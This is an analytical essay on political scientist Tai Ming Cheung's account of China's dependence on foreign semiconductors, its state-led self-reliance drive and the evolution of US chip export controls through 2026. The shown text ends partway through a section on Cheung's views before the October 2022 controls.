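# Tai Ming Cheung on China's Chip Dependence, US Export Controls and the Drive for Self-Reliance

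## Who Tai Ming Cheung is and how he explains China's dependence on foreign chips

Tai Ming Cheung is a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who studies how China links technology, industry and national security. Much of his work builds on the observation that China's leaders want the country to make all important technology at home, and import what it cannot yet make in the meantime. This approach is under particular strain in semiconductors, or chips. China buys huge numbers of them, but the United States and a few allies control much of the software, machinery and factory capacity behind the most advanced ones. Since October 2022, Washington has sharply restricted what Chinese firms may buy.

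Cheung came to the subject through journalism. He told the UC Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), which he now co-directs, that academia is his "third career". He reported for the *Far Eastern Economic Review* from 1988 to 1993, then advised companies on political and business risk until 2002. IGCC's profile, *Tai Ming Cheung*, also lists a doctorate in war studies from King's College London. His first book was about the Chinese military's business ventures in the 1990s, according to The Wire China's *Tai Ming Cheung on Xi Jinping's Militarization of China* (2025). *Fortifying China* (2009) covered the defence industry, and *Innovate to Dominate* (2022) widened the subject to the relationship between innovation and security under Xi Jinping.

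When Cheung started that last book in the late 2000s, most governments still saw China as a partner, he recalled in an interview for UC San Diego Today's *Innovate to Dominate*. By the time he finished, he said, Washington saw a competitor and perhaps a threat. The US Department of Defense funded the decade-long research project behind the book, according to Richard Bitzinger's (2023) review of *Innovate to Dominate*. Cheung specializes in weapons and the institutions that produce them. Most of his evidence comes from fighter aircraft, missiles and warships, which matters when interpreting his view of chips.

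### The techno-security state

Cheung's central concept is the techno-security state. Cheung (2022), in *China and the U.S. Compete for Global Techno-Security Dominance*, a policy brief excerpted from the book, defines it as a regime that puts innovation at the centre and tries to maximize its security. Such a regime builds technological and military strength because its leaders feel threatened and because influential groups at home press for it. The United States is also a techno-security state. In Cheung's view, it differs from China in whether officials direct research from the top, whether the state wins firms' cooperation with rewards or penalties, how far civilian and military work mix, how early leaders perceive a threat, and how the country treats foreign technology.

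The United States has mostly met its own security needs and sold its surplus technology abroad, a position Cheung calls "techno-nationalist primacy". China is also techno-nationalist but lacks that primacy. Its leaders have regarded the United States as a serious technological and military threat since the late 1990s, yet China also gains a great deal from access to American technology and knowledge. Its dependence is a security problem as well as a commercial one, because it relies on the country it is arming against and on that country's allies.

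### How a chip is made, and what China has to buy

A semiconductor is a material that an electrical signal can switch between conducting and not conducting. Philip Wong, a Stanford engineer, compared it in a Hoover Institution interview to a household light switch. A leading processor packs tens of billions of these switches onto a piece of silicon the size of a fingernail or a little larger. Logic chips calculate, and memory chips store data. A third group, which includes sensors and power components, connects electronics to the physical world.

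To make a chip, engineers first lay out its circuits with specialized software, known as electronic design automation, and often license ready-made blocks from firms such as Britain's Arm. The design then goes to a factory, or "fab", where lithography machines print it. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) describes how these machines shine light through a patterned plate, the photomask, onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive layer called resist. Other machines etch the pattern into the wafer and deposit new material, and the fab repeats the cycle for each layer. Finally, workers and machines cut the wafer into chips, test them and package them. Packaging an AI processor is difficult because stacks of high-bandwidth memory have to sit right beside the logic chip to feed it data fast enough.

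Much of the difficulty comes from the wavelength of the light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and can print much finer lines in a single exposure. A fab without EUV can partly make up for it by exposing the same layer several times, but that takes longer and spoils more chips.

The industry labels its generations in nanometres too, with smaller numbers for newer ones. Advanced chips are those at or near the leading edge, including the processors that train and run large AI models. Mature chips come from older processes and go into cars, appliances and many weapons. Some are formerly advanced chips that now sell for less, but the Hoover Institution points out in a study of the chip supply chain that the category also includes specialized products such as sensors, power electronics and parts that must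 survive high temperatures, which require their own skills.

China is strong in some parts of the chip industry. According to Glenn Tiffert's 2023 study of the industry, *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism*, China had 46 percent of the world market for assembly, packaging and testing in 2021, and about a quarter of global wafer capacity. Nearly all of that wafer capacity was in older processes, and some of it was in foreign-owned fabs. Yet chips from companies headquartered in China covered only about 6.6 percent of the country's consumption by value.

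The weak points are chokepoints further up the supply chain: products or tools with so few suppliers that their governments can cut a buyer off completely. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reviewed these chokepoints in a 2026 report. The committee wants tighter controls and so has a reason to stress American leverage, but its account mostly agrees with Tiffert's earlier one.

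| What a maker of advanced chips needs | Main suppliers outside China | China's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Chinese designers still rely on it; Beijing backs Empyrean and Primarius as alternatives |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | The Dutch government has kept it out of China since 2019; no 5-nanometre production at scale |
| DUV immersion lithography | ASML | No equal domestic machine; many Chinese fabs can still buy it |
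| Etching, deposition and inspection tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | Naura and AMEC supply some tools but trail in most categories |
| Leading-edge manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, has not reached high volume in advanced logic |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, has not reached mass production |

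The committee found that Chinese buyers spent $38 billion in 2024 with ASML, Tokyo Electron and the big American toolmakers. TSMC's hold on manufacturing is even tighter. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review puts its 2024 share at over 60 percent of the world's contract chipmaking and 90 percent of advanced contract chipmaking.

No other country makes advanced chips alone either. The historian Chris Miller, in Analyse Asia's *The Rise of Asia from the Semiconductors' POV with Chris Miller*, said that even the United States imports its lithography machines from the Netherlands and its chemicals and materials from Japan, and has its most advanced processors made in Taiwan. A WTO report on global value chains found no economy with a self-contained chip industry. China differs from other countries because its suppliers are subject to governments that regard it as a rival.

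### Importing now, replacing later

Cheung and Mahnken (2023), in *The Decisive Decade*, call it a "fundamental paradox" of the Chinese system that a state so preoccupied with self-reliance depends on imports. (Thomas Mahnken heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington defence think tank.) They argue that self-reliance is China's long-term goal, while imports have met its immediate needs since the 1950s. Cheung calls this combination techno-nationalist dependence.

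China would always depend on foreign suppliers if it only imported technology. To become self-reliant, planners use a sequence called introduce, digest, assimilate and re-innovate, or IDAR. A firm or institute acquires a foreign technology, legally or otherwise, and its engineers learn how it works. They adapt it and spread the skill through domestic industry, and eventually they design something better of their own. Bitzinger stresses that this approach is not unique to China. Japan rebuilt its arms industry on borrowed technology, South Korea did the same in cars and shipbuilding, and Brazil did so in aircraft. These precedents show that the method can work, but Japan and South Korea borrowed as American allies, so their experience is little evidence of how well it works when the country supplying the technology is hostile.

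Cheung sees this strategy as attractive because it is "low-risk, high-reward", whereas building a capacity for original innovation is slow and risky. An importer knows that the product works because somebody else has already paid for the failures. According to ITIF, ASML invested €6 billion in EUV over 17 years. A country trying to invent its own version has to fund years of comparable work without knowing whether it will get a usable machine.

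Borrowing foreign technology has also kept China's share of research spending on basic research low for decades, which leaves the country with less to fall back on when imports stop. Testifying at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023), Cheung said that under China's "absorption-based" approach, the overwhelming share of research money had gone into developing products. Basic research received about 6 percent around 2020, compared with 17 percent in the United States in 2017. China's plan for 2021 to 2025 aimed to raise its share to 8 percent.

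In chips, the rewards have also come more slowly than Cheung's phrase suggests. Tiffert's history of the industry describes what amounts to IDAR, although he does not use the term. China made its first integrated circuit in 1965, seven years after the United States, but had fallen far behind some of its neighbours by the 1970s. Between 1990 and 2014 the state imported machinery, set up joint ventures, sent students abroad, hired experienced expatriates and went after foreign trade secrets. Domestic skill grew quickly, and by 2022 SMIC was mass-producing 14-nanometre chips and had surprised observers with a rudimentary 7-nanometre one. But foreign firms moved faster, and each new generation cost more to enter. By the time engineers had absorbed one generation of the technology, suppliers were selling the next. All of this happened before the October 2022 controls.

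Officials in the Chinese chip industry still defend the method. Wei Shaojun, a vice chairman of the country's semiconductor trade association, summed up techno-nationalist dependence when he said that China imports in order "to catch up better" and expects in time to draw level or even lead. The House committee quotes this remark against him.

### A lithography machine in four steps

A single machine shows which part of IDAR is hard. This example applies Cheung's framework but is not his own.

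A Chinese fab introduces foreign technology when it buys a DUV immersion machine from ASML. Such purchases are common. China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The fab digests the machine as its engineers run it, keep it calibrated and find out what it can do. There is good evidence that Chinese fabs have also assimilated these machines. In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, in an article the committee cites, that Chinese fabs were using second-hand parts and outside engineers to upgrade older ASML machines well enough to keep 7-nanometre production going.

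Re-innovation would mean building a machine as good as ASML's, and owning one doesn't teach a buyer how to do that. ASML largely assembles other companies' best work. Zeiss, a German company, makes the optics, and Trumpf, also German, supplies the laser that generates the light in EUV machines. Each has specialist suppliers of its own. An engineer who takes the machine apart can see what a mirror does but not how Zeiss polished it. To copy the machine, China has to reproduce a chain of firms, each with decades of unwritten experience. Until it does, the machines it already owns need a steady supply of spare parts, software updates and repairs.

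The record supports this. A state plan for 2016 to 2020 called for a Chinese-made immersion lithography machine capable of producing 28-nanometre chips. In 2023 Tiffert judged that China could equip a production line entirely from domestic sources only at 90 nanometres, a far older generation. China is also developing an EUV machine, and CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire* compares the scale of that effort to the American atomic bomb programme.

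The last step is still possible. Jet engines are also notoriously hard to copy, and they gave China's aircraft makers trouble for decades. Christian Curriden, a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2023 that China had replaced many of its Russian engines and might be close to solving the problem for military aircraft. But a chipmaker that has to sell at a competitive price is much less able than an air force to wait or put up with a poor first version, unless the state covers its losses.

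### When the supplier refuses

Every step before the last requires a willing seller. Cheung recognized this before the October 2022 controls, writing in the July 2022 brief that decoupling, the deliberate reduction of technology ties between the two countries, would put the long-term viability of China's "techno-nationalist ambitions" in grave doubt. He expected both sides to lose heavily in ordinary trade, but China to lose far more in security-related technology because it had benefited most from the exchange.

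The 2023 report repeats that passage, except that it now describes the "techno-nationalist dependence model" as being in grave doubt. The change may be only editing, but it matters because a country can lose its method of catching up and keep the ambition. Cheung and Mahnken count the present rupture as the third since 1949. In the first, the Soviet Union withdrew its technical help in the 1960s, which badly hurt China's young defence industry but also forced it to do more for itself. In the second, the United States and Western Europe halted military cooperation after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989. Chinese officials therefore know what a cut-off looks like and how to soften it. Cheung told the commission that defence researchers had probably turned to original innovation well before their civilian colleagues because they had lived under sanctions since the end of the 1980s.

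Cheung's phrase "low risk" needs qualifying, because importing carries little technical risk but a good deal of political risk. The political risk materializes all at once, possibly after years in which cheap and reliable imports have deprived domestic producers of customers. Tan, Dallas and colleagues (2025), in *Driven to Self-Reliance*, treat this as a dilemma for states in general, because the foreign ties that help a country reach the technological frontier also expose it to coercion.

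### What Cheung says about chips themselves

Cheung says rather little about chips, although his argument about dependence seems to fit them well. In the brief drawn from *Innovate to Dominate*, he makes the whole argument without mentioning them, using stealth fighters, aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and the space programme as examples. He doesn't mention chips in his April 2023 testimony either, in the opening remarks or the written statement, although he gave it six months after the new US export controls. He spoke of China's fear of being "strangled" by export controls and sanctions, a word Chinese commentators often use about chips, but he was discussing weapons development.

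Cheung does mention chips in another brief, *Inside China's Techno-Security State*, from September 2022. It lists "high-end universal chips" among the state's mega projects, alongside 5G networks, precision machine tools and earth-observation systems (Cheung, 2022). It also describes the American sanctions of May 2018 on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that built its products around American chips, as a "major wake-up call for Beijing". Cheung uses the episode to explain the leadership's decision to insulate the whole economy from foreign pressure, although people often treat it as a lesson about semiconductors. His theory is about technology in general, so citing him for a theory of chip dependence mostly means extending it.

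Bitzinger, a military analyst in Singapore, thought well of the book overall. He warned that it was "dense" and full of acronyms, but found that it broke a lot of new ground, especially in its chapter on military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology and firms between the civilian economy and the armed forces. He worried that Xi's concentration of power and urge to control everything could discourage the risk-taking China needs to move from borrowing technology to inventing it, and he named next-generation microelectronics among the fields most likely to suffer. Cheung shares some of that worry, but he told the commission that the move from absorbing foreign technology to original innovation would be one of the main forces in Chinese weapons development over the following ten to fifteen years.

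## How the Chinese state organizes the drive for self-sufficiency

Cheung calls the way China's leaders run their most important technology projects "selective authoritarian mobilization and innovation", or SAMI. A few top Communist Party leaders choose a goal, and the state then supplies the money, scientists and factories. In China the method is better known as "Two Bombs, One Satellite", after the crash programme that began in the 1950s and produced nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and satellites.

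Cheung (2025), in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, traces each part of the name to that programme. China was poor and its scientific base was rudimentary, so its leaders had to be selective, and most of the money went to nuclear deterrence. From 1962 the party directed the work through a Central Special Commission, which could order people and institutions across the country to take part. This was easy to justify while China feared attack. Most Chinese engineers of the period copied foreign products, but the weapons scientists had to invent because they had no access to foreign technology. Their innovation was mostly confined to the laboratory, though, and Cheung notes that China built few strategic weapons in those years.

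Cheung credits central coordination with producing China's nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles, crewed space programme and high-performance computers. In *China's Effective Model of Technological Advancement*, the SAMI chapter of his book, Cheung (2022) accepts that research ability mattered but says the main drivers were sustained attention from top leaders and nationwide mobilization.

In July 2022 Cheung wrote that the state could manage only "a select number" of high-priority projects in this way, and that this was by design. Cheung and Mahnken (2022) repeated the point that August in *The Grand Race for Techno-Security Leadership*. They don't spell out why, but the reason follows fairly directly from the rest of the account. Top leaders have limited attention, and they can move a project ahead only if most others wait.

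### From "selective" to "strong"

In November 2025 Cheung revised his SAMI model, changing the first word from "selective" to "strong" for the version Xi has been building since the early 2010s. He calls this version SAMI 2.0 and the earlier one SAMI 1.0. Cheung traces the shift from the first version to the second to the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. China's leaders responded with a programme, known as 995, that paid for many kinds of weapon at once, including anti-ship ballistic missiles, hypersonic systems and stealthy fighters. SAMI 2.0 also puts more weight on original innovation, since the leadership now assumes that China is permanently losing access to Western technology.

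The state may still be selective, and "strong" seems to describe Xi's ambition better than a change in method. In the same report, Cheung refers to a list of one to two dozen megaprojects and leaves open whether officials will add to it or just carry it out. Two dozen is many more than two bombs and a satellite, but few compared with the machines, materials and software that a chip industry needs.

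### Who chooses, and what they can mobilize

Xi Jinping has the final say, and three bodies work under him. A party-military group handles defence science, and the Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission handles technology with both civilian and military uses. The leadership created the newest, the Central Science and Technology Commission, in March 2023 to oversee strategic civilian research. Ding Xuexiang, a materials scientist by training and Xi's former chief of staff, runs this commission. The Ministry of Science and Technology serves as its secretariat and drafts the detailed plans.

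The commission decides on major research projects and directs the national laboratories. According to Cheung, it had approved several big projects but made only one public, on minerals and the deep earth. Outsiders therefore can't see how it ranks chips against its other priorities.

Officials mobilize resources through what they call the "new whole-of-nation system". Under the old system, they usually gave a project to a single research institute. Now they assemble teams from several industries, partly through competitive bids, and try to raise money from investors as well as from the state budget. For the Chang'e 4 lunar mission, for example, they accepted bids from outside the aerospace industry.

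Chinese authorities also organize companies and laboratories into innovation consortia. Two dozen operate at the national level, each under a large state-owned enterprise, with universities, institutes and private firms as members. One works on core electronic components. Cheung sees a pressing need for a second type of consortium in chip manufacturing and high-end chip design. This type connects companies to basic research and helps them turn the results into products.

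China has found it easier to raise money than to develop talent. It spent 2.6 percent of its GDP on research and development in 2023, compared with 3.45 percent in the United States. It funded 33 large scientific facilities between 1960 and 2010, and Cheung expected the total to reach the mid-70s by the end of 2025, although most lag well behind their foreign counterparts. He thinks a world-class system for original innovation will take another one or two decades, because it depends on universities and scientists that China can't produce quickly, even with more money.

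### Military-civil fusion and its successor

Military-civil fusion, the sharing of technology between the civilian and defence sectors, was a mid-level policy before Xi took office. In *The Rise of the Chinese Techno-Security State and its Strategic Implications*, Cheung describes how Xi made it a national priority in 2015 and took charge of a new commission for it in 2017, and how a formal strategy was approved in March 2018. The two sectors had worked separately for decades, and in August 2022 Cheung and Mahnken wrote that fusion had "yet to make a significant impact" on Chinese innovation. They still rated its prospects as good because Xi supported it.

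National strategic integration is the broader successor. Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration*, uses the term as shorthand for Xi's "integrated national strategic system", which is supposed to join economic, technological and security planning at the highest level. Xi first mentioned the idea in 2017 but said little about it in public until March 2023, when he gave military delegates to the national legislature six priorities:

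1. Joint work on strategic research projects, with the aim of self-reliance in high-end technology.
2. Faster progress in emerging and strategic technologies. Cheung lists semiconductors among the critical ones here, along with AI, quantum information and biotechnology.
3. A more resilient defence industry and supply chain.
4. Larger strategic reserves and more strategic infrastructure.
5. Closer coordination of economic development with national defence.
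6. Support for the military's goals for 2027, its centenary, and for its longer-term rise to world-class strength.

Cheung thought that the new science commission and the older fusion commission would most likely run the effort together. Beijing has published almost nothing about how the effort works, so he counted articles using Xi's phrase in *People's Daily*, *Liberation Army Daily*, *Science and Technology Daily* and Xinhua, and on the defence ministry's website. They averaged fewer than 20 a year from 2017 to 2021, rose modestly in 2022 and reached 127 in the first nine months of 2023. He took the jump as a signal that the policy was ready to be implemented.

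Because the party controls all of these outlets, a count like this is decent evidence of what the leadership wants officials to talk about, but much weaker evidence of activity. One speech by Xi can set off dozens of articles that repeat it, without any new laboratory or spending. A lack of articles is just as hard to interpret. Cheung recounts that the authorities censored the phrase "military-civil fusion" in 2019, after it had alarmed foreign governments, but carried on with the work. Someone counting articles that year would have wrongly concluded that the policy was dying.

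### Chips get a target and a fund

The state began its current push to develop its chip industry before most of these bodies existed. In 2014 it set up a national investment fund for the industry, and in May 2015 it announced Made in China 2025, a plan to move Chinese manufacturing from cheap, imitative goods to advanced ones. Planners wanted domestic firms to supply 40 percent of the country's core components and basic materials by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. Commentators usually apply the 70 percent target to chips.

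Chips fell well short of the government's targets. Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang (2025), in *Semiconductors*, a collection for the French think tank Institut Montaigne, write that they were the only one of the plan's ten priority areas to miss them. Chinese engineers had expected this. Cheung cites a 2019 study by the Chinese Academy of Engineering that placed integrated circuits among the five industries, out of 26, with the widest gap to the world's leaders. A 2023 update projected that all five would still lag in 2030. Cheung does not dispute this projection, which is about as close as he comes in the report to a forecast for chips.

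The investment fund, known as the Big Fund, buys stakes in chip companies. It raised about 139 billion yuan in its first phase and put most of the money into manufacturing. A second phase followed in 2019, with about 204 billion yuan and more emphasis on chipmaking tools and materials. The state registered the third phase in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), as much as the first two combined.

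In July 2022 the party's anti-corruption investigators announced a case against Ding Wenwu, the fund's general manager. They also investigated Lu Jun, who had run the firm that managed its investments, and Xiao Yaqing, the minister of industry. Xiao's successor, a veteran of the defence industry, lost the job at the end of 2024, reportedly over suspected corruption.

SMIC and the memory maker YMTC both expanded with the fund's money, so none of this proves that the fund failed. But officials who hand out stakes in dozens of competing companies have many chances to favour their friends, and top leaders can't watch every deal as closely as they once watched the nuclear weapons programme. If Cheung is right that SAMI works because of high-level attention, the Big Fund was always going to be a weaker version of it.

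### Does a method built for bombs suit chips?

The Chinese state was the only customer for its nuclear weapons, needed few of them and could ignore the price. A chipmaker has to make millions of identical products that phone and car companies will choose to buy, and small error rates compound over the many steps of production. If making a chip takes 1,000 steps and each goes right 99.9 percent of the time, only about 37 percent of the chips will work. At 99.99 percent, about 90 percent will. It is hard for a commission in Beijing to order this improvement, because most of it comes from engineers who run the same production line day after day and fix one small fault after another.

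Cheung does not settle the question for chips where he sets out SAMI, and his general remarks support different answers. In 2022 Cheung and Mahnken argued that central coordination is especially useful for emerging technologies, where early state support can achieve more than the market. By that reasoning, it suits quantum computing better than chips, where foreign firms have decades of experience. They also thought that China would need better coordination between state and market to catch up with the United States. Xi's innovation strategy, as Cheung describes it in *The Rise of the Chinese Techno-Security State*, promises something similar, with a larger role for enterprises and experts and an end to micromanagement by officials. In the same chapter, however, he warned that the crackdown on private technology companies could disrupt the whole transformation.

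The economist Goldberg (2024) is more sceptical, arguing in *Taiwan, South Korea's model industrial policy* that government support alone cannot guarantee success in chips. In her view, Taiwan and South Korea succeeded where China had not because they received knowledge from across their borders. If she is right, a better-run commission or a bigger fund wouldn't make up for the loss of foreign partners.

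Duchâtel and colleagues think the state has already found a different method. Chang calls the system "market-driven but state-commanded". Provinces and companies compete, and local governments invest in the companies much like venture capitalists. Central officials then back the winners and merge them into national champions. Many Chinese analysts believe the state deliberately accepts the resulting overcapacity, because the surviving companies are large enough and their prices low enough to take foreign markets.

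The state also guarantees customers, which was never necessary in the old weapons programmes. A Shanghai rule requiring 50 percent domestic sourcing now applies nationwide, and in November 2025 Beijing began requiring new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Huawei coordinates a large network of suppliers better than any ministry could.

This seriously challenges the idea that Beijing can manage only a few projects, but it challenges Cheung less than it first appears, because he already distinguishes direct control from what the economist Barry Naughton calls "grand steerage", where the state sets a direction, spends heavily and leaves much of the detail to others. Chip policy looks more like steerage than Two Bombs, One Satellite. Even so, the coordination is still new. China set its first quality management standard for chipmaking tools and their components only in November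 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Chipmaking Equipment Quality Standard to Boost Industry Competitiveness*. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, led the work. Until then, suppliers had relied on general manufacturing standards.

### Results by late 2026

Chinese toolmakers supplied about 35 percent of the tools installed at fabs in China in 2025, up from about 25 percent a year earlier, Wang (2026) reported in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. Their share by sales is smaller, at about 23 percent, according to the Korean journalist 이 (2026) in *중 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. Price probably explains much of the difference, since one imported lithography machine can cost as much as many cleaning machines. The 35 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of independence, because it doesn't reflect China's reliance on imports for the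 most expensive tools.

Progress also varies by type of tool. Using 2025 data, Tavenner (2026) found in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* that Chinese firms were steadily gaining market share in fabrication tools, above all in ion implanters, deposition, etching and cleaning. Lithography remained one of the weakest segments, and Chinese firms lost some share in every major category of assembly, testing and packaging tools. This pattern fits neither theory perfectly. Developing a lithography machine is the part of the industry most like an old-style megaproject, with one clear goal and a government willing to pay almost anything. Chinese firms have done better where many of them could compete on smaller problems. But lithography is also the hardest of these technologies, so its slow progress doesn't show that central direction was the wrong approach.

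Nine of the ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased revenue by between 13.9 and 49.1 percent in the first half of 2026, but Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, found that gross margins mostly did not rise with it. The two largest jumps in profit came mainly from items unrelated to selling equipment. Orders now stretch into 2027, although Li (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*, warned that component shortages could delay deliveries. The memory-chip maker YMTC wants 70 percent of its tools to be Chinese but still needs foreign tools for its most advanced memory, according to Li (2026), in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*.

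SMIC is growing fast too. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a third more than a year earlier, and its fabs ran at 97.3 percent of capacity, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). Monthly capacity reached about 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers, and customers in China supplied 90.8 percent of revenue. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes industry observers who call the switch to domestic chips irreversible.

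These figures mostly describe mature chips. 凤凰网 calculates that SMIC earned about $1,008 per eight-inch-equivalent wafer, or somewhat under $2,300 for a modern twelve-inch wafer, while leading-edge wafers sell for many times that. High utilization also does not imply high yield, the share of finished chips that work, because a fab can run at full capacity and still throw away half of what it makes. SMIC and Huawei do not publish yields for their most advanced chips, so outsiders cannot reliably judge how efficiently they make them.

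SMIC's 7-nanometre process reached a Huawei phone in September 2023. In May 2026 Huawei announced a new design approach, called Tau Scaling, to narrow the gap with TSMC. Huawei's chip chief conceded that the approach still needs new design software and a way to prevent overheating, according to Counterpoint Research's *China's Huawei reveals chip design breakthrough amid US sanctions* (2026). Counterpoint analyst Brady Wang expected China to narrow the gap in the short term but not close it. Ryu Yongwook, a political scientist in Singapore, told DW that China was "nowhere near" self-sufficiency in chips.

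The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues the same drive. When party leaders outlined it in October 2025, the science minister promised stronger central coordination, more money and a greater effort on shared technologies such as semiconductors. In November, before the plan was adopted, Duchâtel and colleagues listed goals for 2030 that include annual output of 600 billion chips, half of the world's capacity for mature chips and breakthroughs at 3 to 5 nanometres. Subsidized competition among many firms could plausibly achieve the first two goals, but the third depends on lithography, where such competition has so far achieved least.

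## What US export controls do, and how Cheung judges them

The lithography machines that China has found hardest to replace are among the goods that foreign governments restrict most tightly. The Netherlands had already kept EUV machines out of China for three years when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed much broader controls on 7 October 2022. Earlier American controls had mostly singled out companies such as ZTE and Huawei, but the new ones covered advanced chips and chipmaking across the whole country. According to an analysis published by The Republic of Agora (2023), BIS was ultimately targeting China's military use of AI by trying to limit how advanced the country's AI and chip industries as a whole could become.

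### The October 2022 rules, part by part

A Chinese company can get advanced AI chips by buying them, ordering them from a foreign factory, or having them made in China with foreign machines and help. BIS tried to block all three routes.

For finished chips, it required sellers to get a licence for any chip that reached two thresholds. The first was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both, since it performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a legal alternative, the A800, which was essentially the same processor with its links slowed to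 400 gigabytes per second.

The limits on chipmaking tools apply to factories in China that make logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres and below, or memory chips beyond set levels of density. A toolmaker may therefore sell an etching machine to a factory that makes chips for washing machines, but needs a licence to sell the same machine to one that makes advanced phone processors. The limits rely heavily on buyers being honest about what they plan to make.

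The foreign direct product rule applies to goods made outside the United States. If a Chinese firm designs an AI processor and orders it from TSMC in Taiwan, Washington claims the right to block delivery because TSMC makes the chip with American tools, even though the chip may never enter the United States. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of today's controls in light of the Cold War, trace the rule back to 1959. They quote the trade analyst Emily Kilcrease, who said that virtually no chip can be made without some American tool or design software.

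The last part of the controls bars American citizens, permanent residents and companies from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a licence, even if all the equipment is foreign. American toolmakers pulled engineers out of some Chinese fabs within days, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. Even if a fab keeps its machines, such a withdrawal removes the people who know how to get the best out of them.

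### Four years of revisions

BIS took a year to deal with the A800. In October 2023 it issued three rules (summarized in National Law Review) on chips, chipmaking tools and additions to the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that American firms need a licence to supply. BIS dropped the threshold for link speed, so slowing a chip's links no longer exempted it. It also required licences for exports to 43 more countries through which chips might reach China. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to 24 types of chipmaking tool, some software and the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need.

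The second Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. In the spring of 2025 it stopped sales of the H20 and of American chip design software. By August it had allowed both again, reportedly because China had eased its own restrictions on critical minerals. Lind and Mastanduno object that controls lose their military purpose once officials start trading them away in negotiations.

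In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The change took effect in January 2026 through BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now review applications to export the H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips case by case, instead of presuming that they will refuse them. Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that licences carry strict conditions and that Washington raised tariffs on chips in the same performance range at the same time.

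Washington tightened the rules again on 31 May, when BIS confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to an office or data centre elsewhere. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that this requirement dates from November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden presidency, had repeated parts of earlier guidance, so the requirement became uncertain when the administration stopped enforcing the rule.

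A bigger change came on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from advanced chips in foreign data centres. Suppliers now need a licence to ship chips to a data centre if they know it will provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million points on BIS's performance scale. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that work as one count together. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), the two presidents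 were friendly at the meeting but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

The main restrictions in December 2026 are these:

| What a Chinese company wants | US position |
|---|---|
| AI chips better than the H200 | Licence needed; officials presume refusal |
| The H200, its equivalents and less advanced restricted chips | Licence needed; case-by-case review |
| Advanced chips for use outside China | Licence needed wherever the company operates |
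| Large-scale rented computing abroad | Licence needed to supply the data centre; existing providers have until mid-February 2027 to get one |
| High-bandwidth memory sold separately | Licence needed |
| Tools for a Chinese-owned advanced fab | Licence needed; officials presume refusal |
| Tools for a mature-chip fab | Mostly allowed, unless the buyer is on the Entity List |

The H200 entry assumes that the January policy still applies. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in November does not include its withdrawal.

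### Cheung before and after October 2022

In an article published five weeks before the October 2022 rules, Cheung and Mahnken complained that the US government was doing too little. They called recent changes "incremental reforms" and saw "a gaping hole" in controls on emerging technology and on dual-use technology, which has civilian and military uses. They blamed an "ad hoc and underdeveloped" government process and asked for a new institution dedicated to the problem, but did not say what it should control or whether allies should belong to it. They welcomed the new CHIPS and Science Act, which supports chipmaking in the United States. The article gives little guidance on export controls for chips, because the only law it names as an example of the incremental reforms, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018, is mainly about screening foreign investment in American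 companies.

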